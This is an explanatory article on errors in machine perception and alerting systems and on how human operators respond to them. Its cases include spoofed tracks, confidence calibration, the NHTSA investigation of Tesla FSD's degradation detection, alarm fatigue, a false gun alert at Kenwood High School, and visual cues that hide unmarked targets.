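Software can detect every object correctly and still mix them up. Suppose a yacht and a ferry, both about 1,000 m away, cross in the camera's view, and the software swaps their tracks. The yacht is approaching at 2.5 m/s and the ferry at 10 m/s. Each vessel still has a box and a name on the screen, but the software now assigns the yacht's speed to the ferry and predicts that the ferry will arrive in 400 seconds instead of 100. New measurements should soon correct the speed, though the wrong name may stay on the screen much longer.

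Records can also be out of date. A road map may show a lane as open when a repair crew closed it that morning, and a chart may show a buoy where it was before a storm moved it. Some small craft broadcast their AIS position only every 30 seconds. A boat at 12 knots moves 185 m in that time, and the display may not distinguish its old position from a new one.

People can deliberately cause errors in the system's picture, for example by broadcasting false positions, interfering with satellite navigation or changing how an object looks to a detector. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than natural error because the deceiver can choose a falsehood that passes the system's checks. A filter that rejects sudden jumps, for instance, will accept a false track that moves at a plausible speed. The operator then sees a complete and consistent scene, and to find out that it is false needs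 a source the deceiver has not reached, such as the view from the window.

### What a confidence score is worth

Confidence scores would give the operator some warning of these failures if they fell whenever the outputs became less reliable. Confidence calibration is how closely the scores match the share of outputs that are right. To measure it, testers sort $N$ detections into $M$ groups by score. In each group, they compare the average score, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share that was right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections $n_m$ in each group:

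$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector gives 200 boxes a score of about 0.9, and 140 of them are right. That is a share of 0.70, which is 0.20 below the score, so the detector is overconfident on these boxes. If another 300 boxes have scores of about 0.6 and 165 are right, the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its group's share of the 500 boxes, which gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.11.

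An average can hide poor calibration in the conditions that matter most. Suppose 100 of the 200 high-scoring boxes came from clear days, and 90 of those were right, while the other 100 came from fog and only 50 were right. A score of 0.9 is then perfectly calibrated in clear weather but 0.40 too high in fog. If the test had instead contained 1,900 such boxes from clear days and 100 from fog, with the same accuracy in each condition, the overall gap would have been 0.02. A buyer who sees only that figure would have no reason to distrust a score of 0.9 in fog.

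Developers can often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number before the softmax. Dividing the container's scores by 2 reduces its probability of being a vessel from 0.91 to 0.69. Developers choose the number that gives the best fit on a separate set of labelled images, so the correction may fail in conditions those images don't include. It also can't help when the detector misses a boat, because that boat never receives a score.

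### Hazards that a model leaves out

Vision-language models can also leave out a hazard that they are able to report. In the June 2026 preprint *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin tested whether a narrow instruction causes such omissions. Shin combined templates into 100 written scenarios, 64 about chest scans and 36 about driving. Each included the subject of the instruction and one serious hazard that the instruction did not mention. In a driving scenario, the model might have to report on the vehicle ahead while a child enters the road.

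Four models received every scenario with three instructions. In the driving scenarios, the open instruction asked for all hazards, the focused one asked for the lead vehicle's status, and the strict one told the model to mention nothing but the lead vehicle. Two language models then judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard.

| Instruction | Chest scans: answers that mentioned the hazard | Driving: answers that mentioned the hazard |
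|---|---|---|
| Open | About 100% | About 100% |
| Focused | 8% to 53%, depending on the model | 58% to 97% |
| Strict | 0% | 8% to 33% |

The strict result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. The focused result is more worrying. A request for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule does not forbid mentioning a collapsed lung, yet GPT-4o mentioned it in only 8% of its answers. The driving hazards were more conspicuous, and Shin gives this as the reason the models omitted fewer of them.

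Shin repeated the experiment with images by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to chest pictures and asking the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting, but mentioned it in 96% of cases when asked to describe everything. Two Claude models mentioned it in about half of their counting answers.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In 24 of the scan scenarios, under the focused or strict instruction, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%. The GPT-5 result for the focused instruction is based on only nine usable comparisons, because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer.

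A second model can catch these omissions. Shin gave another model the narrow report and the original description, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the report. It found all 24 missing findings but also raised false alerts in three of 24 scenarios that contained no second hazard. That false-alert rate is high for a check that would have to run on every scene.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main experiments, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the focused scan test three weeks later and the judges read whole answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned the hazard in 19% to 20% of cases, up from 8% to 9%. Some of the original answers may therefore have mentioned the hazard after the cutoff, although the models may also have changed between the tests. Both judges were also among the four models tested, and Shin checked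 only one of them for resulting bias. No medical or driving experts scored the answers.

The driving test also used text, so no model had to find a child in an image. It tested which details the models mentioned, and a real camera system would also miss some of what is in view. An officer who uses such a model to report on vessels should therefore not treat a report that doesn't mention a person in the water as evidence that nobody is there.

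### Tesla's degradation detection

A system can check its own inputs by measuring contrast and counting overexposed pixels, by running a separate model that recognises fog or a dirty lens, or by comparing the measurements of two sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial driving automation system, detects the road ahead with cameras alone, so it cannot compare their measurements with those of a radar. Tesla calls FSD's input check "degradation detection", and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it works.

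NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (EA26002), on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Tesla's FSD allegedly fails to detect when its performance is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

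A late alert is of little use at motorway speed. At 29 m/s (65 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 44 m before braking, and the car needs another 60 m to stop if it slows by 7 m/s each second. To stop behind a stationary lorry, the driver needs the alert at least 104 m away, or 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the lorry at constant speed. A driver who has stopped watching the road will need longer to react.

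Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla filed its crash report with the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

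Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert may also have become easier to miss. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, refers to a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks what evidence supported the change. It adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

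NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It wants counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the check. Those figures would measure degradation detection far better than the nine crashes can, because a trip on which FSD warned the driver in time produces no crash report. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting, and the agency planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

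Tesla disputes, at least publicly, that its cameras are inadequate. According to NHTSA, the company said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The July letter quotes a post in which Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these statements match what the system can do. The letter also cites a footnote on Tesla's website in which the company says that drivers must actively supervise FSD.

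Tesla's main safety evidence is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The difference is substantial, but the data are Tesla's own, and drivers choose when to use FSD. The figures also combine all weather conditions, so FSD could have a better record overall and still be worse than manual driving in fog.

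Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis.

Newer software may change how FSD performs. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes in which Tesla claims improved speed handling in bad weather and 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases. The new version also adds "Reality View", in which a generative model draws the car and its surroundings from above. This could help drivers see what FSD plans to do. But a generated scene can look complete even where the cameras recorded very little, so its value in fog depends on whether Tesla clearly marks the parts based on weak evidence.

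### Cameras alone or with radar

Jalopnik quotes Musk's argument for removing radar, which was that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. The point about noise is reasonable. If radar reports a bridge as an obstacle and the software gives that report too much weight, the car brakes unnecessarily, a mistake that a camera-only system would have avoided.

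The comparison with human drivers is weaker because people, who also see badly in fog, usually know it and can slow down. Cameras alone would be enough in the same sense only if the software could detect poor visibility early enough to slow the car or hand over control. This is possible in principle because fog and glare leave measurable traces in an image. NHTSA's findings suggest that Tesla's software did not do this reliably in the crashes under investigation, but they do not rule out a camera system that could.

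Car radar commonly uses waves about 4 mm long, several hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little scattering. Sun glare does not affect them. Critics therefore regard relying on cameras alone as a serious weakness, and Fortune (2024) reports that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to their cameras. Lidar supplies its own light and so copes well with darkness, but fog scatters laser light much as it scatters sunlight, so Jalopnik goes too far in claiming that poor visibility has little effect on lidar as well.

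A second kind of sensor also lets the system detect when the first has failed. If the radar tracks a car 60 m ahead and the camera's software finds an empty lane, one of them must be wrong, and the system can warn the driver before it has determined which. Suppose that in fog the camera misses a moving car 30% of the time and the radar 5%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the car only 1.5% of the time.

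Tesla appears to have studied the limits of a camera-only system. Its earlier response to NHTSA included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for all related test records and messages. The title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded. Jalopnik points out that Teslas built since the company dropped radar lack the hardware, so even if the engineers favoured it, a recall of those cars would probably mean another software update.

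Radar would help least with a stopped lorry in fog. The radar software may discard the echo because the lorry is not moving, and the camera cannot confirm the lorry is there. The 1.5% figure does not apply in this case because the two misses are no longer independent. Designers could make the system warn the driver about every strong stationary echo in poor visibility, but it would then also warn about signs and bridges.

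## Alert thresholds, rare events and false alarms

An aid warns its operator only when a score exceeds the alert threshold, so the threshold determines whether a driver is warned about an ambiguous radar echo. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, describes how the choice of threshold affects the rates of missed hazards and false alarms.

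### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory sorts an aid's decisions into four outcomes. A warning about a real hazard is a hit, and no warning about one is a miss. A warning about something harmless is a false alarm, and no warning about it is a correct rejection. The hit rate $H$ is the share of hazards that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of harmless objects that trigger one.

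Suppose a ship's collision aid gives every track a danger score. Hazardous tracks usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because a vessel that will pass safely can look much like one that won't. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of scores lie. The criterion is where the threshold falls between them. If both sets follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, then:

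$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.95)$ is 1.64. A higher $c$ means fewer warnings, both correct and false.

An aid that detects 95% of hazards and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless tracks has a sensitivity, $d'$, of 3.97 and a $c$ of 0.34. If a stricter threshold reduces these rates to 80% and 0.1%, $d'$ is 3.93 and $c$ is 1.12. Sensitivity has hardly changed, so this is practically the same detector with a different setting. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a higher $d'$, which might come from a better sensor, better software or a longer look at the object.

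### Why most warnings about rare events are false

How many warnings are true also depends on the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs among all the cases examined. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 tracks are hazards. On average, the two settings give these results:

| Setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (95% and 1%) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
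| Higher threshold (80% and 0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 44% |

The last column is the positive predictive value. With the lower threshold, the aid classifies 99% of tracks correctly but gives more than ten false alarms for each true warning, because harmless tracks outnumber hazards by 999 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because an aid that never warned would classify 99.9% of tracks correctly.

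For a base rate $p$, the positive predictive value is:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

If hazards were ten times rarer, only 0.9% of the same aid's warnings at the lower threshold would be correct. A figure that a vendor measured on test data with many hazards is therefore a poor guide to how often the alerts will be correct on an ordinary night.

A low share of true alerts doesn't make the threshold wrong. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one removes about 90 false alarms and adds 1.5 misses, or about 60 fewer false alarms per extra miss. The lower threshold is therefore better if one miss does more harm than 60 false alarms. That is easy to accept when a false alarm takes an officer ten seconds at the window and a miss could sink a fishing boat, but it holds only if the officer goes to the window as readily for the hundredth alert as for the first.

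### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

Operators respond to an aid's silence as well as to its warnings. Joachim Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) distinguishes the two responses. Compliance is acting when the aid warns, as when an officer goes to the window at each alert. Reliance, which has a broader meaning elsewhere in automation research, is relaxing while the aid is silent, as when the officer does paperwork until an alert sounds. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance.

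*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems, with an aid that alerted them to system failures. Participants dealt less well with the failures when an unreliable aid tended towards false alarms. They did worse on their other tasks when it tended towards misses, presumably because they were watching the instruments themselves.

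A later experiment found a less clean separation. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave students a tracking task and a monitoring task. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only the students' reliance on its silence. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both that reliance and compliance with its alarms, and it harmed overall performance more. A plausible reason is that false alarms are conspicuous. An operator who checks an alarm and finds nothing may begin to doubt the whole aid, including its silences.

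However, hazards occur far more often in laboratory experiments than at sea. In the ship example, the lower threshold produces 200 false alarms for each miss, and the officer may never find out about a miss that ends harmlessly. Over months of work, the false alarms can therefore make an officer less willing to act on alerts, while very little corrects the habit of relaxing between them.

### Do false alarms teach people to ignore alerts?

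Researchers call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect, and laboratory evidence supports it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. This is a poor strategy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will miss about three quarters of the real events.

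*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from earlier work on alarms in the workplace. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, found that computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and report that 83% are false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and an intensive-care nurse can face 350 alarms per bed per day.

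Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that the more alarms nurses at a children's hospital had received that needed no action, the more slowly they responded to new ones. This fits the cry-wolf account, but it is a correlation. Nurses who have just dealt with many alarms may also respond slowly because they are busier, or because they know that the patient's sensor keeps slipping.

The best evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore true alerts or respond to them later comes from air traffic control. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined about 500 warnings from actual operations that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that drew no response, but there was no sign that their controllers ignored true alerts or responded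 to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

These findings are compatible if what matters is whether operators can tell a false alert from a true one. Controllers could see the traffic and judge an alert in moments, and about half of their alerts were true. The participants in the 1995 experiment had little besides the alarm to go on. A count of ignored alerts does not distinguish operators who skilfully dismiss false alerts from those who have dangerously stopped checking.

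Conklin and colleagues describe how the second can grow out of the first. On a submarine, a technician's cybersecurity display may list malicious software beside a notice about old printer firmware, and some alerts never clear because the crew cannot fix their causes at sea. The technician learns which types are nearly always harmless and closes them unread. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational, given the history, and catastrophic when a real intrusion occurs. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it on any crew, so they are predicting this behavior, not reporting it.

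If false alarms do reduce compliance, a higher threshold can be safer even though the aid detects fewer hazards. Suppose the officer acts on 60% of alerts at the lower threshold and 90% at the higher one. Of the 10 hazards, the officer then acts on 5.7 at the lower threshold and 7.2 at the higher one. To know which setting is safer, designers would need to measure how operators respond to alerts as well as test the software.

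### Alerts that state a likelihood

A single threshold discards information, because a track scoring just above it triggers the same alarm as one scoring far above it. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) instead proposed alerts with several levels, each indicating how likely the problem is to be real.

The ship's aid could use both of its thresholds in this way. Tracks above the higher threshold would trigger a strong alert, and 44% of strong alerts would be true. Tracks between the two would trigger a weak alert. Every 10,000 tracks would produce about 91 weak alerts, of which 1.5 (1.6%) would be true. The officer could respond to a strong alert at once and look into a weak one when the radio is quiet.

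*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants also worked on a second task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more and did better at both tasks. Letting them check alarms against the raw data improved how they handled alarms under either system. It worsened their performance on the second task only with ordinary alarms, probably because they could not tell which alarms were worth checking.

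Grading alerts does not remove the trade-off. An officer who learns to ignore weak alerts has in effect raised the threshold and will miss the 1.5 hazards among them. The stated likelihood also has to reflect the base rate where the detector is used. Suppose a confidence score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of a gun on a test set in which half of the images contain one. If only one in 1,000 of the objects the detector examines at a school is a gun, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.9%.

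Another proposal, from Conklin and colleagues, is to adjust the alert threshold to the operator's workload. Their system would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would withhold low-value alerts when the crew is busy, but lower the threshold whenever outside communications make an intrusion more likely. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that operators might become complacent about whatever the system handles alone, so they would log every withheld alert and require the crew to review a sample regularly.

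### The Kenwood High School alert

Weapon detection in schools is an extreme case of a low base rate, because cameras constantly record phones, bags and umbrellas and almost never a gun. Baltimore County, Maryland, had installed software from the company Omnilert in all of its schools by spring 2024. The software searches images from existing security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Omnilert's staff review what it flags and forward some of the alerts. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety officials then either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts only for awareness.

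On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student with a bag of Doritos was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The software flagged him shortly before 7:04 p.m. with 90% confidence, according to the students' legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) summarises. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later concluded that the bag alone had not triggered the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

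Omnilert's reviewer was the first human check, and approved the image. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff had verified and forwarded it within seconds (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). Omnilert advertises verification in as little as three seconds, which gives a reviewer little time to identify an ambiguous object and good reason to forward anything doubtful.

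The next check, human review of the images, worked. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. By 7:06 p.m., two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. The system then sent all fifteen recipients a cancellation notice.

The school's principal told investigators that she saw the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. She had opened the link in the alert's text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. At 7:17 p.m. the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students' lawyer disputes her account, saying in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system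 mistook chips for gun* that she overrode the cancellation.

Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 p.m. in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention of the earlier doubt about the object. According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made all four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched their belongings, but found no gun. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture and did not review it first.

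The principal acted on an alert that her colleagues had already rejected, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, where people ignore alerts after too many false alarms. The lawyer claims that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across 165 schools, that would be about one per school every two weeks, perhaps too few for a principal to grow used to them. Officials in the central safety office, however, see them daily.

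At first, Omnilert said the technology had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do by alerting people who could check. The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and replacing text messages with an app. It also said it had retrained administrators and its police partners. When the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The school system told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools. No court has ruled on the allegations.

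Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This is a sound reason for a low threshold as long as a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an official's time. At Kenwood, a false alarm led to an armed police response to four teenagers, so the safety of a low threshold depended on the procedure for cancelling false alarms.

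### How accurate is AI weapon detection?

The main independent figures come from the inspector general. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At these rates, of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the school system and fewer than four required notifying the police.

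The students' lawsuit describes the second figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. As Matthews points out, that is an overstatement, because some of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figure still shows that an alert is of very little use in deciding whether to call the police until a person has checked it.

Alert records cannot show how many guns the software missed. In January 2025, a student with a handgun killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A lawsuit from May 2026 alleges that the system was running and did not identify the gun before the first shots. It also accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting, distance and the gun's visibility limit detection. These claims are also unproven, but changing the alert threshold can't make a camera detect a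 gun that stays under a jacket.

Scanners at the door avoid that problem but have a worse one with false alarms. In Baltimore City, a separate school system, 27 high schools use scanners from Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 daily entries trigger an alert, or about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly always for items such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. This low count could mean that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, as school officials believe, or that they miss weapons, as the US Federal Trade Commission has alleged Evolv's scanners did in several schools.

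Human review does not reliably stop false alarms at other companies either. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun* (Jacobs) describes an alert from ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school. Jacobs adds that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy and that few independent evaluations exist. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms, but judging that system would also require knowing how many false alarms it raised and how many guns it missed.

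Maryland has begun a two-year study of weapon detection in its middle and high schools. The first year was spent documenting which systems schools use, according to MCSS (2025), the state's school safety centre. The study's published reports will omit specific information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects.

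## How cues direct the operator's search

An alert warns the operator that something needs attention, and a cue also shows where to look. The cue may be a box on a ship's camera screen, a symbol that a head-up display projects onto a windscreen, or an arrow in an augmented-reality headset.

### How much time a cue saves

A person looking for one object among many similar ones often has to inspect them one at a time, and on average finds it about halfway through. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use the standard formula for the average search time:

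$$ST=a+\frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of other objects, $T$ is the time to reject each one, and $a$ is the time to confirm the target and respond. With a perfect cue, the person inspects only one object, so the search takes $a+T$.

In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, a perfect cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. From that result, Warden and colleagues calculated that $a$ was 4.6 seconds and $T$ was 0.33 seconds. If the same values applied to an officer looking for a buoy among 30 harbour lights, the search would take 9.6 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with one. Among 100 lights, the uncued search would take 21 seconds and the cued search still 4.9, so a cue saves more time in a more cluttered scene.

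The officer spends nearly all of the remaining 4.9 seconds confirming the target and responding. An officer in a hurry can shorten that time too, but only by checking less carefully whether the software has marked the right light.

### What happens to unmarked targets

A cue can also draw attention away from everything it doesn't mark. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998) with eight military and eight civilian participants. They searched images of hilly terrain on the walls of a room for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet display. For every tank and half of the mines, the display showed an arrow pointing towards the target, then a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. The display never cued the target soldiers, and its cues were always correct.

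In a tenth of the searches, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always close to a tank or a soldier. No cue ever marked it, but it stood out more from the background than the other targets, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority.

Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, with no clear difference in accuracy. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% when it was near a cued tank. Participating soldiers and civilians showed the same pattern, so military training did not prevent this drop in detection.

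Part of this 19-point loss may come from the rules of the experiment. Participants could report only one object per search, and the scene went dark once they did. Someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no further chance to see the device, while someone looking for a soldier spent longer searching the terrain. So the arrow may have shortened the search as well as narrowed attention during it. A ship's officer who looks away from the screen after checking a marked vessel would miss an unmarked one in the same way, although the officer can look again.

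Surgeons use similar guidance from software that shows where structures lie inside the body. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment in which every form of image guidance made participants faster and more precise, but also more likely to overlook a surgical clip. Nine of the ten participants without guidance noticed the clip, compared with 14 of the 40 who had it. Only four of the ten participants whose guidance appeared on a separate screen noticed the clip, so the problem was not specific to graphics laid over the scene. The groups were small, and the original paper did not explain how the researchers determined who had noticed the clip.

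Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) had students search on a desktop screen, through an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. They looked for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that never had a cue. Cues made the routine searches much faster and more accurate in all three settings. Students missed the important target slightly more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in the combined results of about 120 students.

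The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from about one percentage point fewer errors to ten more. Important targets appeared too seldom for a precise estimate, so the interval is consistent with a real loss of a few points, but it excludes a loss of 19 points, at least in these tasks. The evidence that cues hide other targets is mixed, and the size of the loss probably depends on how much time people have and whether they keep searching after finding the marked target.

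### When the cue marks the wrong object

Warden and colleagues' 2023 experiment also tested cues that were sometimes wrong. The 56 students wore an augmented-reality headset in a room containing 48 objects made of toy blocks. Before each search, they studied a picture of one object for five seconds. They then searched for it with no cue or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

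For half of the students, the cue was wrong in 17% of searches. In those searches, the object in the picture was missing from the room and the cue marked a similar one, so the correct response was to report that the target was absent. The researchers had told these students that the cues might not be reliable.

| Cue | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong |
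|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% (the text also gives 57%) |

Without a cue, students were correct 65% of the time. They took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, which suggests that they sometimes had doubts. With the arrow, however, they usually chose the lookalike anyway, and results with the map were almost the same. The icon caused fewer mistakes because students could compare the picture with the object in front of them, but it made them slower than having no cue.

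Despite the mistakes it caused, the arrow improved accuracy overall. It was right in ten of every twelve searches, and students using it were correct about 76% of the time, 11 points more than without a cue. If students had followed the arrow as readily no matter how reliable it was, it would have needed to be right in about 68% of searches to match unaided accuracy. Below about 77%, the icon would have led to more correct answers than the arrow, based on the lower of the icon's two figures. These thresholds are rough because people rely less on a cue that is often wrong, and because each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind.

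In this experiment, a wrong cue never led students away from a real target. On a ship, the box might surround a harmless buoy while an unlit boat lies elsewhere, and the officer would both misjudge the buoy and lose time.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare targets more often even when they have no aid. In 2005, psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If a screener checks 1,000 bags and ten contain a weapon, the higher rate means three missed weapons instead of fewer than one.

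People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when nearly every search finds nothing. They also require stronger evidence before reporting a target, which signal detection theory calls a higher criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. Their 60 participants searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Targets are far rarer in breast screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so mind wandering may not explain as much there.

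Experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Slowing people's responses did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms.

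An aid makes targets more common among the items it marks and rarer among the rest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 bags contain weapons, and that software marks nine of them along with 50 harmless bags. About 15% of the marked bags then contain a weapon, so the screener has good reason to look at them closely. The 941 unmarked bags contain only one weapon. If people become less likely to find a target as it becomes rarer, the screener is less likely to find that weapon than before the software arrived. Better software leaves fewer weapons unmarked, which gives the screener even less reason to expect one in an unmarked bag.

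### Computer marks on medical images

The best measurements of how computer vision affects a human search come from medical image reading, because later tests can often show whether the reader was right. Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on scans, is older than today's neural networks.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of people without medical training as they searched noisy artificial images. People who had computer marks looked at less of each image than people who did not. Marks showing where a target might be improved performance overall, but people missed more of the targets the software had not marked. Marks that instead helped people identify what they had found had no clear benefit and caused no clear loss on unmarked targets.

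The eye tracker recorded the areas that people skipped, which is more direct evidence of a changed search than a count of misses. But the results cannot show which kind of mark is better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) points out that Drew and colleagues compared each kind with no marks and never compared the two directly.

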